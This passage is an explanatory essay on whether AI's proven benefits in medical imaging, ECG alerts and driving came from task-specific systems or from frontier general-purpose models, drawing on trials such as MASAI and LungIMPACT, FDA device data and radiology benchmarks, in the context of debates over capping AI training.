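# Do the medical and driving benefits of AI require frontier general-purpose models?

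## What does the claim say, and which kinds of AI does it concern?

Radiologists already use AI software that marks suspicious areas on scans, chemists use AI to pick molecules worth testing, and driverless cars carry paying passengers in several cities. A handful of companies also build much broader models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer questions, write code and take on work in almost any field that involves text or images. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to cap these broad models through legal or treaty limits on the computation used to train them or on what they can do. They fear that people will lose control of very capable systems, or that someone will use one to build a weapon.

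A common objection to a cap on AI is that it would slow down a technology that finds cancers, speeds up the search for medicines and prevents car crashes, and that people would die as a result. The usual reply is that these benefits are real but a cap would not affect them, because the software that finds cancers and drives cars is a different kind of AI from the kind that worries campaigners. On this view, a government could stop the growth of general-purpose models without giving up any of the benefits.

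### An early exchange

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4. Josh Cason objected to such calls on Twitter, asking for a show of hands from anyone who had a terminal illness or loved someone who did, thought AI might speed up medical work, and could not wait until Christmas on a "make believe moratorium".

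In their blog essay *The costs of caution*, Cotra and Piper favoured slowing down but thought Cason deserved a full answer. About 150,000 people die every day, and sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of these deaths. Tens of thousands of leading researchers work on the problem. If AI could do everything they do, hundreds of millions of copies could work at once, which would be more than a thousand times the present effort. Someone who expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should then see a good chance of one within years of such AI arriving.

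That argument concerns AI that does the whole job of a scientist, not mammogram software. Such AI did not exist when the essay came out, and its benefits are a forecast. Readers disputed how large they would be. One pointed out that scientists designed the covid vaccine in almost no time and that trials, manufacture and distribution took the rest of the time, so extra researchers would soon hit diminishing returns. Another answered that even with years of trials, an AI of this kind arriving in 2035 could bring a cure forward from 2200 to 2040.

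These comments and the "different kind of AI" reply appeared in the same thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that had reposted the essay from Planned Obsolescence. A commenter wrote that if the dangerous AI looks like large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), while the AI for medicine, robotics and autonomous vehicles does not, then caution about language models delays none of these benefits. In a footnote, the commenter conceded that a language model could perhaps automate medical research, or improve itself until it could solve medicine outright. That left the narrower point that caution about language models does not conflict with "progress on medicine now".

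An anonymous commenter objected that more powerful language models would bring more benefits if they did what people wanted, so caution about them does delay something. The same person thought that existing AI could already do a lot of good and that the remaining loss was worth accepting. The commenter and the other participant argued until one of them called the thread unproductive, but they had found where they differed. One was thinking of the kind of AI that medicine and car makers were already using, and the other of benefits that only a far stronger general system could deliver.

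Another commenter raised a different objection to the reply, arguing that a model "merely" as good at viral genomes as GPT-4 is at language would already threaten civilisation. If that is right, a narrow model is not necessarily safe, and a rule aimed at dangerous models could cover some of the biology models that are useful in medicine.

Company heads now make the forecast too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, expects in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The essay still calls for slower progress. In its sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei writes that he moved into AI in 2014 because he believed it would eventually be the best way to speed up biomedicine. He rejects an outright pause as "both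 infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits. Lifland (2026) quotes this passage in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* to argue for a pause. The cures Amodei forecasts would come from models far more capable than cancer-spotting software, so pointing out that such software is a different kind of AI does not answer him.

### Tool AI

The best-known alternative to building ever more capable general systems is called "tool AI". Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, set it out at a technology conference in Lisbon in November 2024. According to Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI*, he said that tool AI could cure diseases and make life safer, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI smarter than people at virtually all tasks) was "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable". Tegmark compared the claim about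 forfeited benefits to a claim that society must either leave all biotechnology unregulated, including human cloning, or go without vaccines. He argued that nobody would accept that, because drug companies develop new medicines while meeting safety standards.

The analogy works against the view that all AI must be accepted or rejected together. It works less well against Amodei's forecast, which is about the benefits of the kind of AI Tegmark wants to forbid. Tegmark's own technical plan also relies on a powerful AI. People would write the specification for a tool, and an AI that nobody trusts would write the code and a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification. People would only have to check the proof. An AI that can do this for any specification is presumably quite general, even though each finished tool would be narrow.

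Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the same institute, develops the position in more detail in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He describes AI systems by their autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and ability to adapt to new tasks), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He argues that the worst risks come from systems that rate high on all three, a combination so far unique to humans, and he reinterprets AGI as "Autonomous-General-Intelligence". Under his proposal, such systems would face the strictest legal liability, and hard caps on computation would also apply. Systems that lack one of the three properties would face lighter rules.

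A driverless car has two of the properties. It is autonomous, since no person tells it when to brake or change lanes, and it is highly competent at driving. It lacks generality, since it cannot read a scan or draft a letter. Aguirre therefore classes it as "narrow and autonomous" and would leave it under existing rules, with no added liability. In the TWiT interview *Beyond Tool AI*, he grouped driverless cars with AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that a machine with general human-level intelligence ought to be able to drive, but that driving does not require such intelligence. Software that marks mammograms for a radiologist is even further from the danger zone, because it lacks generality and usually leaves the decision to a doctor.

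Tool AI is a broader category than narrow AI, though people often treat them as the same. The chapter *Engineering the future* in Aguirre's essay allows smart, general systems that answer questions but take no actions, and general systems at human but not superhuman level. A chatbot that helps a doctor reach a diagnosis could qualify as tool AI. The claim that tool AI is enough is therefore weaker than the claim that narrow AI is enough, and evidence that general models help patients would count only against the claim about narrow AI.

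Aguirre expects that a world without AGI "may lose surprisingly little". People have barely begun to use existing systems, and many of the most capable systems for images, speech and scientific prediction are narrow and need far less computation than a cap would allow. Aguirre also thinks that human researchers with good tools can do much of what enthusiasts expect from AI researchers. Aguirre admits that cures will take longer and calls this "a real cost", but argues for patience because "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards" of a later, safer AGI. Cason was writing about the people who would not get those rewards, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day on the path without superintelligence.

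### Three kinds of system

Aguirre's "narrow AI" covers chess programs, voice assistants and AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. That category is too broad for sorting medical and driving systems, which range from small programs with a single job to large models that serve a whole field, so three categories work better.

A task-specific system is one that developers train for one job and must retrain before it can do another. The mammogram software, for example, learns from breast images that doctors have labelled, so it cannot detect a broken wrist.

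A specialised foundation model is a large model trained on data from one field, which researchers then adapt to many tasks in that field. One example is ESM-2, which a team at Meta trained on millions of protein sequences by hiding parts of each sequence and having the model fill them in. The model learned a good deal about how proteins work from this task. Biologists have since adapted it to predict a protein's shape and judge the effect of a mutation, but it has no use outside biology.

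A general-purpose model learns from very broad data and can take on tasks in many fields, including tasks it wasn't trained for. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict text, and it turned out to have abilities that OpenAI had neither planned nor predicted. Campaigners for caps single out this property. A chess program may play a move that no one foresaw, but it can only play chess, whereas the range of things a general-purpose model might do is hard to know in advance.

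A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable at a given date. GPT-4 was one in 2023, but newer models have long since overtaken it.

Regulators who want to distinguish between models usually use the amount of computation in their training, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Aguirre gives about 2×10²⁵ FLOP (a 2 followed by 25 zeros) for GPT-4, and 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ for the general-purpose models of its time. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break, they would need around a billion years to do that many. Training computation is easy to count but only a rough guide to what a model can do, and Aguirre concedes that better algorithms could make any fixed limit obsolete.

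Distillation, in which developers train a small, fast model to imitate a large one, blurs the line between task-specific and general-purpose AI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a set of small models that it had trained on the written reasoning of its much larger model R1. Developers can use the same method to make a small program that does one medical job. The finished program would be task-specific, but developers would have used a general-purpose model to train it.

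### What "require" can mean

Someone who says that a medical gain required a general-purpose model may mean that the system that produced the gain was such a model or contained one. This is a historical claim, and engineers' papers and company documents can usually settle it.

They may instead be claiming that nobody could have got the gain without a general-purpose model. That is harder to settle, and it can have a different answer. Suppose a hospital uses a general-purpose chatbot to pick out the referral letters that mention possible cancer. A small program trained on a few thousand old letters might have done as well. Aguirre thinks that for nearly any "discrete well-defined task" that a person can do, developers could probably train a narrow system to do it better. This doesn't cover a doctor talking to a patient with five vague complaints, because that task is neither discrete nor well-defined.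 Medicine also contains thousands of small jobs and rare diseases, each too minor to justify the cost of its own program, and one broad model might cover many of them at little extra cost.

Both claims leave out the possibility that a general-purpose model is necessary but an existing one is good enough, which matters a great deal for caps. The anonymous commenter's remark about doing good with existing AI suggested this, as did Aguirre's about how little use people have made of current systems. A cap on training stronger models does not take away the ones that companies have already released, so if last year's model can sort the letters, those patients lose nothing under a cap.

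Defenders of fast progress can fairly reply that every model now called "already good enough" was once at the frontier. A cap at the level of GPT-4 in 2023 would have blocked any benefits that later models have brought patients, and nobody in 2023 could have listed those benefits. Counting only the benefits already seen can therefore understate what a cap would prevent. This does not show that the next model will save lives, but it does mean that the date of the model matters. A benefit that needed a 2025 model is evidence against a cap at the 2023 level, which would have blocked that model, but is little evidence against a cap at the 2026 level, which would have allowed it.

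The evidence on any particular gain has to show what system ran in the clinic or the car, and whether a general-purpose model helped build that system, for instance by labelling the training data, serving as the large model in distillation, or writing code for the engineers. If one did, the evidence also has to show which generation it was, because a model that was at the frontier when the work began may since have become cheap and ordinary.

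The last question is which outcome the researchers measured. Passing a medical exam does not show that a model helps patients. When software finds more tumours, it may take years of follow-up to learn whether fewer patients die. Crashes per million miles are much closer to what people care about, provided that the comparison is with human drivers on the same kinds of road.

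## What kind of AI produced the proven gains in medical imaging?

Among AI systems that detect abnormalities in medical images, those for breast screening and colonoscopy have the strongest evidence of benefit, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. Researchers have tested both in randomised trials, which assign people by chance to care with or without the software. The breast screening software is easy to classify because several research teams have described how it works.

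In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram (a breast X-ray) and decide whether the woman should come back for more tests. The second reader catches some cancers that the first misses. But double reading takes a lot of specialist time, and more than 99% of the women screened have no cancer.

### How the software reads a mammogram

Screening programmes have built up very large archives of mammograms, with the radiologist's decision in each case. *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* attributes the progress of mammography software mainly to this supply of data. Developers label images from such archives, usually using a biopsy to confirm cancer and counting a scan as normal if the woman was still free of cancer some time later.

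The developers then train a convolutional neural network, a program that slides small filters across an image to detect patterns such as edges and spots, and combines these into larger shapes. The network gives each labelled mammogram a score for how suspicious it looks. If a woman who had cancer gets a low score, the training procedure slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise that score. After many rounds, the developers test the network on mammograms that were not used in training.

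The largest Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), used version 1.7.0 of Transpara, a commercial product by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. ScreenPoint's training database is private, but researchers who worked with the software have published the database's size. Version 1.5.0 was trained on about 200,000 mammograms, including 10,000 malignant and 5,000 benign cases, according to *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process*. By version 1.6.0, the database held over a million images, more than 20,000 of them with cancer. *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time* reports that the images came from machines in 10 countries, made by five manufacturers.

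Transpara runs two detectors on a new scan, one for calcifications (tiny specks of calcium) and one for soft-tissue changes such as lumps and distortions. The software merges their findings into suspicious regions and scores each region from 1 to 100, according to *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system*, which describes version 1.6.0. It then scores the whole examination from 1 to 10. In version 1.7.0, the most suspicious finding determines this score, and ScreenPoint set the scale so that roughly a tenth of examinations get each value, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*.

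A score of 10 means that a mammogram is among the most suspicious tenth, and most women with that score do not have cancer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of past mammograms from Norway's screening programme, found that version 1.7 gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening caught. If screening catches six cancers in every 1,000 women, about five of them will be among the 100 women with a score of 10, and nearly all of the other 95 will be healthy.

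The software is a task-specific system that uses only the current mammogram. Version 1.7.0 does not consider a woman's age or risk factors and cannot compare her scan with an earlier one, according to *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*.

ScreenPoint's engineers could not have used ChatGPT or GPT-4 to build the version of Transpara tested in the Swedish trial. Transpara first won regulatory approval in 2018, and radiologists began using version 1.7.0 in the trial in April 2021. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The best-known general-purpose models of 2020 worked with text and could not have labelled a mammogram.

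### The MASAI trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the trial's main results. The researchers enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and left 19 out of the analysis. After a radiographer took each woman's images, the computer system that stores them used a random number generator to assign her to one of two equal groups. The women and radiographers didn't know the assignment, but the radiologists did because they could see the software's output.

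In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. In the other group, Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw every score in this group, and for scores of 8 and above they also saw marks on the suspicious regions. People still decided whom to recall.

Most of the saving in radiologists' time comes from the triage rule. Reading every woman's mammogram twice takes 2,000 readings per 1,000 women. If nine in ten women need one reading and one in ten needs two, the total is 1,100, or 45% less. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, reports a measured cut in reading workload of 44.2%.

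The radiologists with AI did far fewer readings but caught a larger share of the cancers. Sensitivity, the share of cancers found at screening, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.031). The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last one. The improvement held across ages and breast densities and for invasive cancers, but not for in-situ cancers, which have not yet grown into the surrounding tissue.

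The extra detection did not increase false alarms. In both groups, about 15 of every 1,000 women without cancer had to come back for tests that turned out to be unnecessary, a specificity of 98.5%.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, and the researchers designed the trial to check that fewer readings did no harm. They decided in advance that AI-supported screening would count as "non-inferior" if the data could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above the control group's. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 12% lower with AI.

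That 12% comes from small numbers, about 82 women against 93 in groups of roughly 53,000. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The software narrowly passed the test of doing no harm, because 1.18 is below the limit of 1.20. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. If the software made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about four times in ten (p = 0.41).

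The interval cancers in the AI group also looked somewhat less dangerous. In that group, 75 were invasive, against 89 in the comparison group, and 38 were larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced, against 48. Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive and draw no formal conclusion from them.

A bigger problem is that interval cancers fell much less than detection rose. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. On these figures, most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, and finding them sooner may have made treatment easier. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. All of them count as successes in the sensitivity figure. It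 is not yet known whether fewer women die.

### Is the result specific to Sweden?

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* covers two other large prospective studies besides MASAI, which also found more cancers with AI, by varying amounts. In ScreenTrustCAD, researchers replaced one of the two radiologists with software and found about as many cancers as before (1.04 times as many). In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each scan, the AI-STREAM study found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with software support and 5.01 without. Pooling these with MASAI gives 13% more cancers, with a range from 17% fewer to 55% more, but the reviewers advise against using that figure because the studies addressed different questions.

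Studies of routine screening are larger but provide weaker evidence, because they did not assign the software at random. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, while recall rates were about the same. After Denmark's national programme introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, which includes both results, focuses largely on the concern that better detection also finds harmless tumours.

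The gain in MASAI required a network trained on mammograms, not a frontier general-purpose model. Researchers started the trial in 2021 and published its main outcome in 2026. Most large trials with results by now tested software that predates current general-purpose models, so a defender of frontier models could object that the proven gains were bound to come from narrow software. A better model might have found more cancers, so frontier models could still bring future gains.

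The Norwegian study gives some idea of how much room for improvement is left. Version 2.1 of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had caught, up from 87.1% for version 1.7. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed or which grew later, the share stayed at about 45%. The study also compared version 2.1 with other systems on a standard accuracy measure, the probability that the software ranks a random woman with cancer above a random woman without it. Version 2.1 and one commercial rival reached 0.928, a second commercial rival reached 0.921, and a model that researchers had trained on Norwegian data reached 0.925.

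The paper suggests that the software may be near a plateau, and that the harder problem is now combining it with radiologists. If the limit is what a single mammogram shows, a more powerful model would not overcome it. If the limit comes from ignoring the woman's age, history and earlier scans, a system that used them might do better, and it could still be task-specific.

### Heart tracings and deaths

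Few trials of medical AI have measured deaths. In *When medical AI is lifesaving* (2024), Topol wrote that none of the 88 published randomised trials he and his colleagues had just reviewed had reducing deaths as its main goal. A team in Taiwan then published a trial with that goal.

In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues tested software that reads an electrocardiogram (ECG), a quick recording of the heart's electrical activity. Their network learned from past ECGs and survival records to estimate a patient's risk of dying. The software sent the doctor a warning if the risk was above the 95th percentile for the general population. About 10% of the hospital patients exceeded that threshold, because hospital patients are sicker than average.

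The trial involved 39 doctors and 15,965 patients at two hospitals. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the group whose doctors got the warnings, and 4.3% in the group whose doctors did not, a difference of seven deaths per 1,000 patients. The estimated 17% reduction in the risk of death was only narrowly statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 1% to 30%.

Almost all the benefit was among patients with high-risk ECGs, whose risk of death fell by 31%. Topol put this at about 7 fewer deaths per 100 such patients, as good as or better than the most effective treatments in medicine. These patients were a tenth of the total, so this is consistent with 7 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients overall.

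Nobody knows exactly how the warnings helped, but it was probably because doctors gave the high-risk patients more intensive care after a warning. Deaths from heart problems in this group fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, which accounts for only about two of the seven deaths avoided per 100 patients. In the control group, a high-risk ECG also predicted death from cancer and from sepsis, so the software seems to have detected that a patient was gravely ill, whatever the cause.

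Two hospitals are a small sample for such a large claim, and many of the paper's authors stand to gain financially if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system use the algorithm. However, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, included no other randomised trial with a reduction in deaths as its primary outcome. The software is as narrow as Transpara. Topol notes that it uses deep learning but not a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most other large language models.

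A larger ECG trial, also in Taiwan, measured speed of treatment in 43,234 patients. The software looked for a type of heart attack in which a blocked artery needs reopening at once. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that the median time from arrival to that procedure among emergency patients was 82 minutes with AI alerts and 96 minutes without. The trial's researchers declared no financial interest. Fourteen minutes can matter for this condition, but the figure measures time to treatment, not survival.

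Not every ECG alert changes what happens to patients. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* describes a trial of software that flags hospital patients whose hearts may pump weakly. An ultrasound of the heart can confirm this, but the share of patients who had one was about the same in the alert group (17.1%) and the control group (17.3%). Deaths were also about equal, at 4.3% and 4.5%. These were secondary outcomes, but they suggest that an alert does little for survival if doctors don't change their care in response.

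### When faster reading did not help

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of the same problem. The trial, LungIMPACT, included 93,326 chest X-rays requested by general practitioners at five English hospital trusts between July 2023 and December 2024. The software, qXR from the Indian company Qure.ai, looks for 29 types of abnormality, such as lumps or fluid around the lungs.

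The software marked the X-rays in both arms of the trial, so radiologists could always see its findings. It also sent an alert for each suspicious X-ray so that a radiologist could read it straight away, but only on randomly chosen days.

The alerts cut the median time from X-ray to report from 47 hours to 34, but they did not clearly speed up the later steps. A worrying X-ray is normally followed by a more detailed CT scan. Among patients who had a CT scan within two weeks, the median wait was eight days with or without the alerts. Patients with lung cancer were diagnosed after 44 days with alerts and 46 without, a difference well within chance. They started treatment after 76 days with alerts and 72.5 without. Their cancers were no less advanced at diagnosis with alerts than without.

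The reason is probably the wait after the report. Saving 13 hours on the report made no difference to people who then waited days for a CT scan. English guidance calls for a scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day, but only 172 of the patients had one the same day. England has few scanners for its population and too few radiologists.

In an earlier study by the same team, radiographers read each X-ray immediately, without an alert, and sent patients with suspicious results for a CT scan that day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, although the study included only 49 cancers.

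LungIMPACT tested one product's alerts, not whether hospitals are better off with the software than without it. Radiologists may have been able to make more use of the software. In 53 of the 558 lung cancers, it had flagged something on an X-ray that the radiologist reported as normal. Those patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both the software and the radiologist had flagged an abnormality. But false alarms were common. Experts reviewed 26,505 X-rays on which the software and the radiologist's report disagreed, and found nothing to act on in 21,511.

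Patients would have waited in the same queue for the scanner even with a more capable model. General-purpose models might take over office work such as booking scans and chasing appointments. That could help, since Woznitza and colleagues attribute some of the delay to hospitals' limited capacity to organise the next steps, but it would not supply more scanners.

### What the FDA has authorised

Hospitals can buy many more products than the handful covered by the trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices for sale, including software, and publishes a list of those that use AI. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, copied the list in October 2026 and counted 1,614 authorisations up to the end of June. The FDA's radiology panel had handled 1,230 of them (76.2%), and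 heart devices came next with 154. The number of authorisations per year rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025.

There are fewer distinct devices than entries, because each new version of a device can get its own entry. Alshahrani estimates 1,195. About a quarter of the entries are imaging machines, such as CT and ultrasound scanners, that include some AI. That AI may only clean up the picture, so the total number of entries is a poor guide to how many programs look for disease.

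*Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) lists the usual explanations for radiology's lead. Hospitals digitised their images early, large sets of labelled scans exist, and scanner makers could add software to machines they already sold. The tasks are also well defined, which is where Aguirre expects narrow systems to do best. Radiology's share has fallen from a peak of about 86% in 2020–2022 as other specialties have caught up a little.

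Authorisation does not prove that a device improves patient outcomes. Companies took 96.2% of the listed devices through the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, a news article on a study in *PLOS Digital Health*, reports that only 3 of 1,059 AI devices in radiology had registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. MASAI is therefore very unusual. Hospitals may also never use some of the authorised devices.

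No device on the FDA's list used generative AI or a large language model as of September 2026, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Mesko's institute compiled a database of AI devices before the FDA had one. The FDA's list can't yet confirm the claim directly, but the agency says on its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page that it will look for ways to tag devices that contain foundation models, including language models. The FDA has, however, already cleared some specialised foundation models.

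The absence of language models from this list is good evidence about which AI produced the gains so far, because American hospitals have bought their authorised imaging software from it. It is weaker evidence about what language models could do for patients, because the rules for them are unsettled. The 510(k) route requires comparison with an older device, and none exists for the first device of a new type. In 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how to judge generative AI devices, with an approach loosely modelled on the training of doctors, and invited comments until 19 October.

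## Can general-purpose models read medical images as well as specialised ones?

Each product in the imaging trials did one task or a few related ones. A hospital that wanted help with fifty conditions might need dozens of products, and developers would need labelled scans for every condition. Specialised foundation models and general-purpose models such as GPT-6 and Gemini can both cover many conditions. The best specialised models score highest on most of the 2026 tests, but general-purpose models have improved quickly and now lead on some tasks.

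### How developers build a foundation model for scans

A radiologist has to mark every scan in a labelled training set, which makes such sets small and expensive. Hospitals also hold millions of unmarked scans, and the developers of a foundation model can start with those. They use self-supervised training, in which the training task is made from the images themselves. Some developers hide patches of each scan and train the network to fill them in, much as Meta's team did with protein sequences for ESM-2. Others make two altered copies of a scan, perhaps one cropped and one darkened, and train the network to give both copies nearly the same description (a list of numbers) and to give other scans different ones. To do either task well, a network has to learn what organs look like, how they vary between people and which differences come only from the scanner.

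The developers then train the network on a particular task, such as detecting appendicitis, with a much smaller set of labelled scans. A task-specific system has to learn everything from its labelled cases, including what a normal abdomen looks like. After self-supervised training, the network already gives similar descriptions to scans with similar anatomy and abnormalities, so it mainly has to learn from the labels which descriptions go with appendicitis. This helps most with rare diseases, because even a large hospital may have only a few dozen cases.

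Medical archives are another cheap source of training material, since a radiologist has already written a report on nearly every scan. Developers can train a network to match each scan to its own report rather than another patient's. They often combine the two sources. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) describes RadFM, a radiology model trained first on 15.5 million 2D images and 500,000 3D scans, and then on three million radiology examples.

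### Aidoc's CARE

In January 2026 the FDA cleared a product by the Israeli company Aidoc that flags 11 urgent problems on CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis, including appendicitis, a blocked bowel and injuries to the spleen or liver. Aidoc adapted the product from CARE, its own foundation model. Aidoc compared it with one of its older products, which flags tears in the wall of the aorta and also came from a foundation model.

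The clearance summary from the FDA (2026) omits the model's size, the number of training scans and the computation used. In the test it describes, three senior radiologists judged 1,769 different past scans from six US sites, with 280 scans for each condition. The software's sensitivity ranged from 94% for kidney stones that cause a blockage to 99.3% for spleen injuries, and its specificity ranged from 95.7% to 99.3%.

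About half of the test scans for each condition showed that condition, a far higher share than an emergency department would see. At the measured rates, about 24% of patients with none of the 11 conditions would set off at least one false alert if the errors were independent. The share may well be lower if the errors cluster on the same confusing scans. Aidoc (2026) says the product gives roughly a tenth as many false alerts as the best single-condition software, but the FDA study did not measure the accuracy of any rival product.

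CARE sends an alert after 45 seconds on average, and a radiologist still reads every scan. The FDA cleared CARE for sorting the queue, not for diagnosis. A faster alert may not lead to faster treatment, as LungIMPACT found with chest X-rays. The clearance study did not follow patients, so it did not test this for CARE.

The approach is spreading anyway. The FDA has cleared a second CARE product for four other problems, including collapsed lungs and large aortic aneurysms. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, agreed to pay hospitals extra for eligible inpatients from 1 October, according to AuntMinnie. In January, Aidoc expected to cover all CT and X-ray work within 18 months.

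### A model for brain scans

Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026) explain much more fully how they built their model, Neuro-VL, in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*. Neuro-VL is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The team, at the University of Michigan, collected 961,683 MRI and CT studies of the head and neck from the university's hospital system. The studies came from 440,236 patients over three decades, and each had a radiologist's report.

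They first trained an image network to match each study to individual sentences from its report and to a summary of the report. They connected this network to Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose language model that anyone can download. They then taught the combined system to answer questions using 740,000 examples that GPT-5 models wrote from the reports. Another 230,000 examples compared a patient's earlier and later scans.

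After each round of training, experts questioned the model and looked for mistakes. Early versions tended to agree when a question named the wrong diagnosis, so the team added examples in which the question made a false assumption and the correct answer rejected it.

The training took little computation by the standards of general-purpose models. The 970,000 examples came to 3.6 billion tokens (pieces of text or image). A common rule of thumb is six operations (FLOP) per token for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The model has eight billion parameters, so one pass over the examples takes about 2×10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of Aguirre's figure for GPT-4. This estimate leaves out the training of the image network and the far larger amounts of computation that went into Qwen3 and GPT-5.

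Zhao and colleagues tested Neuro-VL on 31,975 questions about the location, appearance and diagnosis of abnormalities. The scans came from recent patients at their own hospital and from 24 public datasets. Neuro-VL beat GPT-5.4, a frontier model from March 2026, on 16 of 17 groups of questions, and by 15.9 percentage points on average. On children's scans, it answered 89.2% of questions correctly, compared with 61.8% for GPT-5.4. The gap was smaller for describing what had changed between two scans, 87.5% compared with 81.6%.

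The widest gaps came from misleading questions. On 320 normal scans, the researchers asked about a disease that wasn't there and named its location. Neuro-VL avoided inventing a serious abnormality 97.3% of the time, compared with 51.4% for GPT-5.4. On scans with a real tumour or stroke, GPT-5.4 was right 99.6% of the time when the question contained the correct diagnosis, but 44.5% of the time when it contained a wrong one. Neuro-VL's score fell only from 95.1% to 90.2%. This weakness matters in practice because a doctor who asks about a scan usually suspects something already.

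Neuro-VL had some advantages in these tests. GPT-5 models wrote its training examples and many of the test questions, so it had been trained on similar wording. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 at a medium reasoning setting, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. The tests used only existing scans. A study of doctors working with Neuro-VL is under way, and the team plans to test it on new patients.

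### Tests against radiologists

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), which a team at Ashoka University in India first published in September 2025, is the best-known comparison with human experts. It uses 50 difficult X-ray, CT and MRI cases, each with one clear diagnosis that could be made from the image alone. An exact answer earned one point and a partly correct one earned half. Four radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees 45%. The best model, GPT-5, scored 30%, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%.

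Those scores went out of date within weeks. In November 2025 the team gave the same 50 cases to Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 51% on Google's website and averaged 57% over three runs through the API (*Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, 2025). In one case, an inflamed appendix, GPT-5 had failed to locate the appendix and had diagnosed a different bowel problem. Gemini 3 Pro located it, described the swelling around it and ruled out several similar conditions.

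A second version of the exam, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases and also tests whether models are less confident when they are likely to be wrong. Each answer includes a confidence rating. A confident correct answer earns the most points, a confident wrong answer loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists earned 988.7 of 2,000 possible points, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, earned 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists.

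The frontier models' remaining weakness on this exam is therefore largely overconfidence, as several would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. Models newer than Claude Fable 5 are now available, so the gap may have shrunk again.

Open models and models trained specifically for medicine did worse on RadLE 2.0 than the commercial frontier models. The Neuro-VL result seems to conflict with this because the two tests reward different things. RadLE 2.0 covers rare diagnoses from all over the body, which favours the very broad medical knowledge of a large general-purpose model. Neuro-VL handles one part of the body, for which its developers had nearly a million studies.

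### Where each kind of model leads

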